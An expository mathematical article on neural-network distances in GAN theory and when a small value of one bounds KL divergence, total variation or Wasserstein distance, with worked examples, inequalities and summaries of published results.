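# When neural-network distances control KL, total variation or Wasserstein distance

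## What is a neural-network distance, and how does it differ from KL, total variation and Wasserstein distance?

A neural-network distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. To compute it, one fixes a set of neural networks that each turn an input into a single number, and searches for the network whose average output differs most between the two distributions. The size of that difference is the distance. Machine-learning researchers use it to train and evaluate generative models, which produce new images, sounds or text resembling those in an existing collection. The main older measures from probability theory are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, total variation and the Wasserstein distance, and mathematicians have long known what a small value of each implies. What a small neural-network distance implies depends heavily on which networks are in the set.

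Neural-network distances come from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN's generator maps random noise to an output, such as an image, and so defines a distribution over outputs, Q. Its discriminator maps an output to a score, and training pushes the scores up on samples from the distribution of the real data, P, and down on samples from Q. Training alternates this step with one that adjusts the generator's weights to shrink the gap between the two sets of scores. If the data record what a person does, that person is the demonstrator and the generator is an imitator. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs only samples from P, not a formula for it. The first GANs measured the gap with a classification loss, which the Wasserstein GAN of Arjovsky and colleagues (2017) replaced with a difference of average scores.

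### One formula, several distances

A difference of averages, maximized over a set of functions, is an integral probability metric (IPM). Müller (1997) gave the family this name in *Integral Probability Metrics and Their Generating Classes of Functions*, finding it more intuitive than the older label, "metrics with a ζ-structure". For a set F of real-valued functions, the definition is

d_F(P, Q) = sup over f in F of | E_P[f] − E_Q[f] |

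where E_P[f] is the average of f under P, and "sup" is the largest value, or the least upper bound if no single f attains it. A larger set F can only make the distance larger or leave it alone. F cannot contain everything, though. If some f has a gap of 0.01, then 1,000 times f has a gap of 10, and so on without limit. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, work out this extreme case: with all measurable functions in F, the distance is 0 if P equals Q and infinite otherwise. A useful F therefore needs some cap, and the choice of cap is what separates the familiar distances from one another.

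The Wasserstein distance, W1, is the IPM over all 1-Lipschitz functions. A function f is 1-Lipschitz if its values at two points never differ by more than the distance between the points, |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y), which limits how steep f can be. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, W1 also equals the least average distance that grains of sand must move to reshape a pile distributed as P into one distributed as Q.

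If f can be any function with values between 0 and 1, the IPM equals total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. If f equals 1 on an event A and 0 elsewhere, the gap in averages is P(A) − Q(A). The largest gap over all the allowed functions is reached by an f of this form, with A the region where P has the higher density. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to analyze a GAN with an unrestricted discriminator.

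Many papers instead let f range from −1 to 1, which doubles the gap because the optimal f is then +1 where P has the higher density and −1 elsewhere. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, multiply by ½ to cancel the doubling, so their total variation runs from 0 to 1. Müller leaves the factor in, as do Sriperumbudur and colleagues, so their total variation runs from 0 to 2. A value of 0.1 on the 0-to-2 scale is 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, which the formulas and figures below use.

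For the neural-network distance, F is the set of functions that one network architecture can compute with weights inside a fixed limit. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, credit the name to Arora and colleagues (2017). Bai, Ma and Risteski (2019), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, call the same quantity the neural net IPM. On a bounded domain, the weight limit bounds the slope and output range of the usual networks, so their distance is at most a constant times W1 and at most a constant times total variation.

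How far the neural-network distance can fall below these other distances depends on which functions the networks can compute. For example, suppose the discriminator is a single linear unit, f(x) = wx with |w| ≤ 1, and we compare two normal distributions with mean 0, one with standard deviation 1 and the other with standard deviation 10. Every such f averages to 0 under both distributions, so the neural-network distance is 0. W1 is about 7.2, because turning the first distribution into the second requires stretching it to ten times its width.

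A result of Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues suggests that capping slope and output does not by itself cause this kind of failure. They consider the set of all 1-Lipschitz functions with values between 0 and 1. On a domain of diameter D, the IPM over this set is at most W1 and at least W1 divided by the larger of 1 and D, so it still controls W1. The result assumes that every function within the caps is available, but a network of fixed size computes only some of them.

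### KL divergence

KL divergence has a different construction. If P and Q have densities p and q, then

KL(P||Q) = E_P[ log p(X) − log q(X) ]

With the natural logarithm, KL is measured in nats. Swapping P and Q generally changes its value. The forward KL, KL(P||Q), averages over the target distribution P, and the reverse KL, KL(Q||P), averages over the generator's distribution Q.

This asymmetry rules out KL as an IPM, since the IPM formula gives the same value in either order. KL belongs to the φ-divergences, which average a convex function φ of the density ratio p/q. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove the more general result that total variation is, up to scaling, the only non-trivial φ-divergence that is also an IPM. KL is still related to differences of averages, because the forward and reverse KL, when both are finite, add up to the average of log(p/q) under p minus its average under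 q.

KL depends on ratios of probabilities, while total variation depends on differences. In an example from Gibbs and Su, two distributions are equally far from a third in total variation but not in KL. Let U be uniform on ten outcomes. Let P give probability 0.6 to one outcome and 0.1 to each of four others, and let Q give 0.2 to each of five outcomes. Both P and Q are at total variation 0.5 from U, but their KL divergences from U are 1.075 and 0.693 nats. P's divergence is larger because it makes one outcome six times as likely as under U, while Q makes no outcome more than twice as likely.

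The forward KL is infinite whenever P gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under Q, and for the reverse KL the roles switch. This matters for images, which many researchers believe lie close to a low-dimensional surface in the space of all pixel arrays. Bai and colleagues point out that if P and Q lie on two such surfaces that do not coincide, KL is infinite however close together the surfaces are. Heavy tails can also make KL infinite, even when both densities are positive everywhere. If P is Cauchy and Q is normal, −log q grows like x², whose average under P is infinite.

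### Which distance controls which

These measures form an order of strength, in the sense that a small value of a stronger one forces a small value of a weaker one. KL is at the top. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( KL(P||Q) / 2 )

and since total variation is symmetric, the reverse KL works equally well on the right-hand side. Total variation in turn bounds the Wasserstein distance:

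W1(P, Q) ≤ D · TV(P, Q)

Here D is the diameter of the space. Jacobs (2024), in *Drawing with Distance*, proves the bound for finitely supported distributions, with D the diameter of the two supports taken together, which can be much smaller. The bound holds because we can leave in place all the probability that P and Q share and move only the remaining fraction, TV, no farther than D. If the space is unbounded, its diameter gives no finite bound. Gibbs and Su cite an example in which Q is a point mass at 0, and P puts probability 1/n at the point n and the rest at 0. Total variation is then 1/n, but W1 is 1 for every n.

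Unbounded spaces need a condition on the tails instead. A random quantity Z is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ² if log E[exp(λ(Z − E[Z]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ, which makes large deviations at least as rare as under a normal distribution with variance σ². The survey *Concentration of Measure Inequalities and Their Communication and Information-Theoretic Applications* (2015) presents a theorem of Bobkov and Götze that turns this into an exact criterion. The transport inequality

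W1(P, Q) ≤ √( 2σ² · KL(Q||P) )

holds for all Q if and only if every 1-Lipschitz function is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ² under P. One direction of the proof takes two steps, which also appear in *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012). A standard variational formula for KL implies λ(E_Q[f] − E_P[f]) ≤ KL(Q||P) + λ²σ²/2 for any 1-Lipschitz f and any positive λ. Dividing by λ and choosing the best λ leaves √(2σ² · KL(Q||P)) on the right, and the largest left-hand side over all f is W1.

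The tail condition applies to KL's second argument, so a bound from the reverse KL needs a sub-Gaussian target, and one from the forward KL needs a sub-Gaussian generator. The condition is often easier to check for the generator. Lipschitz functions of standard normal noise are sub-Gaussian in any dimension, by a theorem in the same 2015 survey, so a generator that feeds such noise through a network with Lipschitz constant K meets the condition with σ² = K².

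For example, let P be a standard normal distribution on the line and Q the same distribution shifted by 0.1. KL is 0.005 nats in both directions. Total variation is about 0.040, below the upper bound of 0.05 from Pinsker's inequality. W1 is 0.1, which equals the upper bound from the transport inequality.

The neural-network distance is the weakest of the four. If every discriminator in the set has Lipschitz constant at most L, the neural-network distance is at most L · W1, so any upper bound on W1 in terms of total variation or KL also gives an upper bound on the neural-network distance.

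None of these inequalities reverses in general. A small total variation does not bound KL. For example, if P is uniform on n points and Q is uniform on all but one of them, total variation is 1/n but the forward KL is infinite. A small W1 bounds neither total variation nor KL, because point masses at 0 and ε are only ε apart in W1, while their total variation is 1 and both KL divergences are infinite. On a finite space, however, W1 does bound total variation. If distinct points are at least d_min apart, then TV ≤ W1/d_min. A small neural-network distance does not bound W1, as in the example of linear discriminators. Bai and colleagues note that much richer networks also fail when Q is uniform on a large enough finite sample from P.

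### An event with probability one in a million

How often a generator does something that the target almost never does may matter most, and averages can hide it. Suppose P gives an event E a probability of one in a million. How large can Q(E) be if one of these distances is known to be small?

A total variation distance of 0.1 between P and Q means that the probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most 0.1. If P(E) = 0, for example, Q(E) can be as high as 0.1.

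For KL one needs a formula with only two outcomes, E and not-E. Write a for P(E) and b for Q(E). Splitting the average in the definition of KL according to whether E occurs gives

KL(P||Q) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) + R

The remainder R is the sum of the KL divergences between P and Q within E and outside it, weighted by a and 1 − a. KL divergence is never negative, so R is never negative either, and the two-outcome part is a lower bound on the full KL divergence. Q attains this bound when it has the same relative probabilities as P inside E and outside E, and differs from P only in the total probability of each region.

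If the forward KL is 0.1 nats and a is 0.000001, the first term is only about −0.00001, because it is multiplied by a. This leaves −log(1 − b) ≈ 0.1, so b ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. The forward KL is therefore hardly better than total variation for this purpose, because it averages over the target's outputs, and E almost never occurs among them.

In the reverse direction a and b trade places, and the condition becomes

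b log(b/a) + (1 − b) log((1 − b)/(1 − a)) = 0.1

Try b = 0.012. The ratio b/a is 12,000, whose logarithm is about 9.39, so the first term is 0.1127. The second is −0.0119. The sum is 0.1008, slightly too high, and the solution is just under 1.2%. Here the large log-ratio has b as its weight rather than a, which is why the reverse KL gives the tighter limit. (Pinsker's inequality on its own would have given only 22% in either direction.)

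| Bound on the distance | Largest possible Q(E) | Bound that would keep Q(E) to 10 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation ≤ 0.1 | 10% | 0.000009 |
| Forward KL ≤ 0.1 nats | 9.5% | 0.0000067 nats |
| Reverse KL ≤ 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.000014 nats |
| W1 ≤ 0.1 | 100% | none without geometry |

Even 1.2% is about 12,000 times the target's rate. The last column gives the bound, calculated from the same formulas, that would keep Q(E) to at most ten times the target's rate. All three bounds have to be around one in a hundred thousand, so the advantage of the reverse KL nearly disappears.

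Forward KL can be infinite while reverse KL stays finite, as two extreme generators show. A generator that never produces E but otherwise matches P has an infinite forward KL and a reverse KL of about one millionth of a nat. Forward KL is also infinite for a generator that produces only E, with outcomes in the same relative proportions as under P, but its reverse KL is only log(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats.

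W1 allows 100% because it counts how far probability moves and takes no account of which boundaries it crosses. Let E be the set of numbers from 1 upward, and let P put almost all its weight at 0.95 and one millionth at 1. If Q puts everything at 1, then W1 is just under 0.05 and Q(E) is 1. A limit on Q(E) requires some clearance around the event. Let E_r be the set of all points within distance r of E, and take f(x) = max(0, r − d(x, E)), which is 1-Lipschitz, equals r on E and vanishes outside E_r. Comparing its averages under P and Q gives

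Q(E) ≤ P(E_r) + W1/r

A W1 of 0.1 limits Q(E) to about 1% if the target's ordinary outputs all lie at least 10 units away from E, but it gives no useful bound if they come right up to the edge of E.

If some discriminator in the set outputs a positive constant c on E and 0 elsewhere, then Q(E) is at most P(E) plus the neural-network distance divided by c. If the set contains no such discriminator, and no combination of its discriminators approximates one, a small distance need not limit Q(E).

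This matters because one usually cannot train on the stronger distances directly. KL requires densities, which most GAN generators do not supply. Total variation and W1 require a search through all bounded functions or all 1-Lipschitz functions, which is infeasible, so in practice the search is restricted to neural networks. Training can therefore give an upper bound on the neural-network distance, but only if the discriminator is close to the best in its class, since a poor one understates the distance. The general inequalities above show only that a small KL, total variation or W1 implies a small neural-network distance. Zhang and colleagues note that the neural-network distance may be small even when the two distributions are very different by standard measures. Under what conditions on the target, the generator and the discriminators does a small neural-network distance bound the others?

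## How can the distance be near zero when the distributions are far apart?

Discriminators richer than the single linear unit of the earlier example can also miss a large difference. Let the target P be the standard normal distribution, and let the generator's distribution Q give −1 and +1 probability ½ each. Both distributions are symmetric about 0 and have variance 1, so their first three moments (the averages of x, x² and x³) are 0, 1 and 0. A cubic discriminator f(x) = a + bx + cx² + dx³ therefore averages to a + c under both P and Q, and the IPM over cubics is exactly 0, whatever the cap on the coefficients. Linear and quadratic functions are special cases of cubics, so they also give 0.

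By the other measures P and Q are far apart. Total variation is 1, because Q puts all its probability on two points that have probability zero under P. Both KL divergences are infinite for the same reason. To find W1, note that the cheapest way to turn the normal distribution into the coin is to move every positive number to 1 and every negative number to −1. W1 is therefore the average of ||X| − 1| under P, which comes to

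W1 = 2 · [ (0.3413 − 0.1570) + (0.2420 − 0.1587) ] ≈ 0.535

Inside the square brackets, the first difference comes from the numbers between 0 and 1, and the second comes from the numbers above 1. The factor of 2 accounts for the negative numbers.

The cubics can be replaced with a single rectified linear unit (ReLU), the standard building block of modern networks, which outputs max(0, wx + b), with w between −1 and 1. With w = 1 and b = 0, its average is ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5 under the coin and 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 under the normal distribution. No other allowed w and b give a larger gap, so the neural-network distance for this class is 0.101, less than a fifth of W1. A slightly larger network, with units that bend at −1, 0 and 1, can compute the function ||x| − 1|, whose gap is the full 0.535.

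Polynomials of higher degree can separate this particular pair, since the fourth moment is 3 under P and 1 under Q. But if Q instead outputs 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 and −√3 with probability 1/6 each, its first five moments match those of the normal distribution. This example comes from Gaussian quadrature, a method for computing integrals from a few points. With suitable weights, k well-chosen points match the first 2k − 1 moments. So for polynomial discriminators of any fixed degree, some Q on finitely many points is at distance exactly 0 from P.

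### Why a different loss does not help

One might blame the difference of averages and hope that a loss derived from KL would notice more. Liu, Bousquet and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Approximation and Convergence Properties of Generative Adversarial Learning*, prove otherwise for a wide family of GAN losses. The family includes f-GANs, whose losses come from φ-divergences. For KL, the f-GAN objective is the largest value, over the allowed discriminators v, of

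E_P[v] − E_Q[e^(v−1)]

If v can be any function, the largest value is KL(P||Q). To see the effect of a restriction, rewrite the expression as

( E_P[v] − E_Q[v] ) − E_Q[ e^(v−1) − v ]

The first part is the difference of averages. The second is a penalty that is never negative and equals zero when v is the constant 1. In the coin example with cubic v, the first part is always 0, so the best choice is v = 1 and the objective is 0, even though the true KL divergence is infinite.

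Conversely, suppose some function g in the class has different averages under P and Q. Adding a small multiple t of g to v = 1, with the sign that makes the gap positive, increases the gap in proportion to t. The penalty grows only like t², because its minimum is at v = 1, so the objective is positive for small enough t. The objective is therefore zero exactly when all the averages match.

Liu and colleagues prove this for discriminators that are weighted sums of a fixed list of smooth features plus a constant, on a compact space. The result is the same for every φ-divergence their framework admits, which they call counterintuitive. Changing the divergence may change how training proceeds, but the perfect generators are still the distributions whose feature averages match the target's.

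A neural network fits the same description when its hidden-layer weights are fixed, because its output is then a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. The full objective takes the largest value over all settings of the hidden weights, so a generator gets a perfect score only if it produces the right average for every hidden feature the architecture can form. This analysis assumes the generator can produce any distribution. *The Inductive Bias of Restricted f-GANs* (2018) extends the characterization of the optimal generator to cases where the generator, like the discriminator, comes from a limited family.

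Matching every feature that a network can form is a much stronger condition than matching three moments. Zhang and colleagues show that, on any compact domain, even single ReLU units with bounded weights make the distance zero only when P equals Q. On the line, this is because the average of max(0, X − b), as a function of b, has slope −P(X > b), so two distributions that agree on all these averages agree on the probability of every interval. A distance of exactly zero would therefore show that P equals Q, but training at best yields a small positive distance. In the coin example, the gap already shrinks to a fifth of W1, and it can shrink much further when Q has more points.

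### A finite list that fools every network

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, show how far. Consider discriminators with p parameters and outputs between 0 and 1. Let L limit how fast the output can change as the parameters change. Draw m independent points from P, and let Q be the uniform distribution on those points. Their theorem gives a universal constant c such that, if

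m ≥ c · p · log(Lp/ε) / ε²

then the neural-network distance between P and Q is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − e^(−p) over the draw. Nothing in the theorem restricts P, which may be continuous and may have any number of separate peaks.

The claim needs a proof because it covers all the discriminators at once, including one chosen after looking at the m points. For a single discriminator chosen beforehand, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the error, meaning the difference between its average over m random points and its average under P, exceeds ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−mε²/2). To extend this to infinitely many discriminators, we can scale the parameters so that they lie in a ball of radius 1 and choose a finite grid of settings, called a net, such that every setting is within ε/(4L) of a grid point. Moving a discriminator to its nearest grid point changes each of its two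 averages by at most ε/4, so if every grid point has an error of at most ε/2, every discriminator has an error of at most ε.

A net of this kind needs at most (1 + 8L/ε)^p grid points. Adding up the failure probabilities over all of them gives at most

2 · (1 + 8L/ε)^p · e^(−mε²/2)

The first factors grow exponentially in p and the last shrinks exponentially in m, so a sample size proportional to p is enough to bring their product below 1. This happens once m is slightly above 2p · log(1 + 8L/ε)/ε².

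For a discriminator with a million parameters, ε = 0.1 and L = 1, the formula gives 200 million times log 81, or about 880 million points. If L is 1,000, it gives about 2.3 billion. L can grow exponentially with the number of layers, as Arora and colleagues point out, but the formula uses only its logarithm.

A billion points is many more than the early GANs' image collections contained, but very few compared with the number of possible outputs of a high-dimensional distribution. Suppose each output of P combines 100 independent yes-or-no features, all equally likely, so that there are 2^100 possible outputs, or about 10^30. A generator confined to 880 million of them produces fewer than one in 10^21. Total variation is then 1 to within 20 decimal places, the forward KL is infinite, and the reverse KL is about 49 nats, yet no discriminator in the class has a gap above 0.1. Each missing output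 is so rare that its absence barely changes any average, although together the missing outputs make up almost all of P. Whether trained models lose rare behaviors in this way is an empirical question.

The theorem gives a number of points that is always sufficient, but fewer can be enough. The coin fools the cubics, which have four coefficients, with two points. Training the discriminator on more data from P does not help. Arora and colleagues note that the limit comes from the number of parameters, and that the proof holds for any number of samples. They compare the result with earlier work on pseudorandomness, in which a short random seed yields strings that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones.

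A single neural network can also produce such a Q. The same paper builds one by combining roughly p log(p/ε)/ε² small generators, each aimed at one point, and using one extra noise input to select among them. For any target distribution, discriminators with p parameters can barely distinguish the network's output from the target. The network's size is of order p²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. In the example above that is at least 10^14 parameters, so the construction proves that such a generator exists, but not at a size anyone would train.

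Arora and colleagues also conclude that if the human visual system resembles a network of moderate size, a small neural-network distance may be enough to make generated images look realistic to people, even when the generator has not learned the distribution. In that case, however, people who inspect samples by eye could also miss the lack of variety that the discriminator misses.

### Estimating the distance from samples

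So far the averages under P have been exact. In practice one has a sample of n outputs from P, and hence only the empirical distribution P̂, which gives each sample point probability 1/n. For a single function, the sample average is off by an amount of order 1/√n. A discriminator is the best of many functions, though, and a search over a large enough class will turn up some function that happens to fit the accidents of the sample. Rademacher complexity measures how much room a class leaves for this. Attach a fair coin flip s_i, equal to +1 or −1, to each sample point X_i, and ask how well the class can match these meaningless labels:

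R_n(F) = E[ sup over f in F of | (1/n) Σ s_i f(X_i) | ]

The average is over both the sample and the coin flips.

Whether the complexity shrinks as the sample grows depends on the function class. For linear functions f(x) = w · x with |w| ≤ 1, the best w points along the sum of the vectors s_i X_i. If all the inputs have length at most 1, the random signs make the cross terms cancel on average, so the mean squared length of that sum is at most n. The complexity is then at most 1/√n in any dimension. If the class instead contains every function with values between −1 and 1, and no two sample points coincide, some f equals s_i at every X_i, so the complexity is 1 for any sample size.

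A short argument connects this quantity with the distance. Imagine a second independent sample in place of the exact averages under P. Exchanging X_i with its partner in the second sample changes no probabilities, so one can put a random sign in front of each difference f(X_i) − f(X_i′) without changing the overall average. Splitting the sum into its two halves then gives

E[ d_F(P, P̂) ] ≤ 2 R_n(F)

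Bai and colleagues prove that, with n samples from each of the target and the generator, the average error in the measured distance is at most 4R_n. Here R_n is the largest complexity over the distributions under consideration.

Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to a trained generator, and their bound does not depend on the generator's size or flexibility. For single ReLU units on the unit ball, suppose training finds the generator with the smallest measured distance. Its true distance then exceeds the smallest achievable one by at most (4√2 + 4√log(1/δ))/√m, with probability at least 1 − δ, where m is the number of samples from P. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.1 with 99% confidence therefore requires about 20,300 samples, regardless of the dimension of the data.

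Ji and Liang (2018), in *Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance*, show that no estimator can improve the rate at which the error shrinks as the samples grow. Given n samples from P and m from Q, for every estimator there is a pair of distributions on which, with probability at least ¼, its error is at least a constant times the larger of 1/√n and 1/√m. One of their proofs compares two cases. In the first, P and Q are the same Gaussian, so the distance is zero. In the second, their means differ by an amount of order 1/√n, where n is the smaller sample size, and the distance is of that order too. The samples look so similar in the two cases that no procedure can reliably tell which case produced them.

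The obvious estimator, the distance between the two samples, attains this rate. For ReLU networks, Ji and Liang find that the error scales with the size of the inputs and the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices. Their upper bound also grows with the square root of the depth, while their lower bound doesn't depend on depth. The bound of Arora and colleagues depends instead on the total number of parameters. Ji and Liang's upper and lower bounds are far apart because of their constants. If the inputs have length at most 1, the product of the norms is 1, and each sample has 10,000 points, the lower bound on the error is 0.0017, and the upper bound for a five-layer network is about 0.19 at 95% confidence. Quadrupling the size of both samples halves both bounds.

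With these results, one can measure the neural-network distance. Ji and Liang say that a small measured distance guarantees that the generated distribution is close to the true one. This is correct if "close" means close in the neural-network distance, but the finite list shows that a small measured distance does not guarantee closeness in total variation, KL or W1.

### The price of a stronger distance

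The natural remedy is to use a larger class of discriminators, such as all 1-Lipschitz functions, which gives W1. W1 is zero only when the distributions are equal, and a small W1 rules out generators that miss most of a well-separated target, but W1 is hard to measure.

Let P be a Gaussian in d dimensions with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1/d, so that the squared length of a draw averages 1. The squared distance between two independent draws averages 2, and in high dimensions nearly all pairs lie close to √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. In 1,000 dimensions, the probability that two draws are within 1.1 of each other is below 10^(−23). Two samples of a billion points each form 10^18 pairs, so the probability that even one pair is that close is below one in 100,000. When no pair is that close, any plan that turns one sample into the other must move all of its probability a distance of at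 least 1.1. W1 between the samples is therefore at least 1.1, although both came from the same distribution and the true W1 is 0. Arora and colleagues prove more generally that this happens with high probability for any sample size that is polynomial in the dimension.

The error can reverse the ranking of generators. A generator that always outputs the zero vector is at a W1 distance of about 1 from the sample, because the sample points have an average length of about 1. A perfect generator is at 1.1 or more from the sample, so minimizing the exact W1 to the sample would rank the constant output above the correct distribution. A generator that memorized the sample would rank above both, with a measured distance of about 0, even though its true W1 distance from P is also above 1.1.

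The original GAN loss has a similar defect when the discriminator is unrestricted. It then corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences from P and from Q to their equal mixture and is never more than log 2. The divergence between two separate samples from one continuous distribution reaches that maximum. Arora and colleagues show that it stays within 1/m of log 2 even after both samples are blurred with a little Gaussian noise.

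They observe that the Wasserstein GAN avoids this problem in practice because its discriminator is a neural network. It therefore has both the reliability and the weakness of a neural-network distance.

| Discriminators | Coin against normal | Sampling error with m samples in d dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Cubics with capped coefficients | 0 | order m^(−1/2) |
| Single ReLU units | 0.101 | order m^(−1/2) |
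| All 1-Lipschitz functions (W1) | 0.535 | order m^(−1/d) |
| All functions from 0 to 1 (total variation) | 1 | does not shrink |

The last column applies to bounded domains. Zhang and colleagues give the W1 rate, which holds for d above 2. At that rate, reaching an error of 0.1 in 100 dimensions takes on the order of 10^100 samples.

Both halves of this dilemma follow from a single inequality. Suppose a class of discriminators generalizes from m samples, meaning that the sample averages of all its functions are simultaneously close to their averages under P. Then the distance between P and the empirical distribution of the sample is small, even though the empirical distribution is supported on only m points. The property that makes the measured distance trustworthy therefore also guarantees a small distance for a generator that has memorized the m samples. No choice of discriminators avoids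 this if the generator is unrestricted.

The argument depends on that last condition. It uses one particular Q, the uniform distribution on a sample, and a given family of generators may contain nothing like it. Bai and colleagues build on this with a condition called restricted approximability, which requires the discriminators to separate only the members of one family from each other, about as well as all Lipschitz functions would.

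## When does a small distance bound the Wasserstein distance?

Restricting the generator is one response to this dilemma, but a small neural-network distance limits some differences between P and Q even when both are arbitrary. If every discriminator has nearly the same average under P and Q, so does every weighted sum of discriminators whose weights are not too large. A bound on W1 therefore follows whenever such sums can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function.

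The ±1 coin and the normal distribution illustrate this. The function ||x| − 1|, whose gap between them equals W1, is a weighted sum of four ReLU units and a constant:

||x| − 1| = 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x) + 2 max(0, x − 1) + 2 max(0, −x − 1)

The constant has the same average under both distributions, so it doesn't contribute to the gap. Each unit has a gap of at most 0.101, the neural-network distance for single ReLU units. The absolute values of the weights add up to 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6, so the gap of the whole function is at most 6 × 0.101 = 0.606, compared with a true gap of 0.535.

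### What a distance of zero implies

The linear span of a discriminator class is the set of all weighted sums of its discriminators, plus any constant. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the span is dense in the bounded continuous functions, the neural-network distance is zero only when the two distributions are equal. "Dense" means that for every bounded continuous function g and every ε > 0, some function in the span is within ε of g everywhere.

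If the distance is zero, every function in the span has the same average under P and Q. Replacing g with a function in the span that is within ε of it changes each average by at most ε, so the averages of g under P and Q differ by at most 2ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, they are equal. Bounded continuous functions include ramps steep enough to approximate the indicator of any closed set, so P and Q assign the same probability to every closed set and are therefore the same distribution.

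On a compact domain the condition is also necessary. If the span fails to approximate some continuous function, then by the Hahn–Banach and Riesz representation theorems there is a nonzero signed measure against which every function in the span integrates to zero. The span contains the constants, so the measure's positive and negative parts have equal total mass. Rescaled to total mass one, they are two different distributions that no discriminator in the class can separate.

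Only the span of the class has to be dense, so the class itself can be very small. Leshno and colleagues proved in 1993 that, for units of the form σ(w · x + b) on a compact domain, with σ continuous and all weights allowed, the span is dense if and only if σ is not a polynomial. Single ReLU units therefore satisfy the condition, while polynomial units such as cubics do not.

In practice, training keeps the weights inside a fixed limit. For ReLU units the limit doesn't change the span, because max(0, λt) = λ max(0, t) for positive λ, so a unit with large weights is a multiple of a unit with small ones. Zhang and colleagues write that sigmoid and tanh units lose the property when their weights are limited. This seems too strong, because the span puts no limit on the factors multiplying the units. Differences between units with nearby parameters, multiplied by large factors, approximate the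 derivatives of σ(w · x + b) with respect to w, and at w = 0 those derivatives give every polynomial in x. Polynomials are dense on a compact domain, so the distance is still positive whenever P and Q differ. However, the limit makes very large factors necessary, so the distance may be very small.

### Why convergence gives no number

Training leaves a small positive distance, so Zhang and colleagues also consider a sequence of generators whose distance from P tends to zero. If the span is dense, the sequence converges weakly to P, meaning that the average of every bounded continuous function under the generators converges to its average under P. On a compact domain, weak convergence is equivalent to W1 tending to zero.

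The theorem describes a limit and does not indicate how small W1 is at any particular distance. For example, let P be uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, with density ½, and let Q have the density ½(1 + cos(kπx)) for a whole number k. Larger k means finer ripples. On the line, W1 is the total area between the two cumulative distribution functions. Here they differ by sin(kπx)/(2kπ), up to sign, and the area is

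W1 = 2/(kπ²)

The gap of a ReLU unit that bends at b is the signed area between the same two curves to the right of b. In a signed area the positive and negative ripples cancel, leaving at most one ripple's worth. The neural-network distance for single units comes to

1/(k²π²)

For k = 1, W1 is 0.203 and the neural-network distance is 0.101. For k = 100, they are 0.00203 and 0.0000101. Both tend to zero as k grows, as the theorem requires, but W1 is 2k times the neural-network distance, and this factor grows without limit. So for single ReLU units, W1 cannot be bounded by a constant times the neural-network distance. Zhang and colleagues note the same for neural-network distances in general.

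*ReLU integral probability metric and its applications* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) mentions the largest difference between the characteristic functions of P and Q as another distance that is zero only when P and Q are equal. But McCullagh observed in 1994 that it would be a poor measure of how far apart two distributions are.

### Counting the weights

To get a number, one has to keep track of the weights. Write δ for the neural-network distance between P and Q, and suppose that g = w₀ + w₁f₁ + … + wₙfₙ, where the fᵢ are discriminators. The constant w₀ cancels in the difference of averages, and each discriminator contributes at most |wᵢ|δ, so

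| E_P[g] − E_Q[g] | ≤ ( |w₁| + … + |wₙ| ) · δ

There are usually many ways to write the same g, and the best bound comes from the one with the least total weight. Zhang and colleagues call this least total (strictly, the greatest lower bound of the totals) the variation norm of g. In the coin example it is 6. The bound on g's gap is then its variation norm times δ. (The same inequality, applied to the log-density ratio, gives a bound on KL.)

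The variation norm also explains why larger networks can help even though single units already have a dense span. Adding discriminators may leave the span unchanged, but it can lower the variation norm of a given function and never raises it. For example, adding a network that computes ||x| − 1| directly reduces that function's norm from 6 to at most 1.

Most 1-Lipschitz functions are not exact sums of finitely many units, so an approximation error enters as well. Let ε(r) be the largest error that remains, at any point of the domain, when one approximates g as well as possible by functions with variation norm at most r. Zhang and colleagues call this the error decay function. If f is such an approximation, split the gap of g into three parts:

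| E_P[g] − E_Q[g] | ≤ | E_P[g − f] | + | E_Q[g − f] | + | E_P[f] − E_Q[f] |

Each of the first two parts is at most ε(r), and the third is at most rδ. This holds for every r, so one may take the best:

| E_P[g] − E_Q[g] | ≤ the smallest value over r of 2ε(r) + rδ

A larger r allows a closer approximation but multiplies the neural-network distance by a larger factor. If the error ε(r) falls like r^(−κ) for some κ > 0, choosing r = δ^(−1/(κ+1)) makes ε(r) and rδ equal, and the bound becomes 3δ^(κ/(κ+1)). The weak convergence theorem also follows from this inequality. With r = δ^(−1/2), the bound is 2ε(δ^(−1/2)) + δ^(1/2), and both terms go to zero as δ does if the span is dense.

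On the interval from −1 to 1, one can carry out the whole calculation by hand. Take any 1-Lipschitz function g, divide the interval into N pieces of length h = 2/N, and connect the values of g at the division points with straight lines. The resulting function f differs from g by at most h/2. It is also a sum of ReLU units: one for the initial slope, and one for each later change of slope. All slopes lie between −1 and 1, so the first weight is at most 1 and each of the other N − 1 is at most 2. The total is at most 2N − 1, which is less than 4/h. Hence

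W1 ≤ h + 4δ/h

and the choice h = 2√δ gives W1 ≤ 4√δ, whenever 1/√δ is a whole number. A neural-network distance of 0.000625 therefore guarantees a W1 of at most 0.1.

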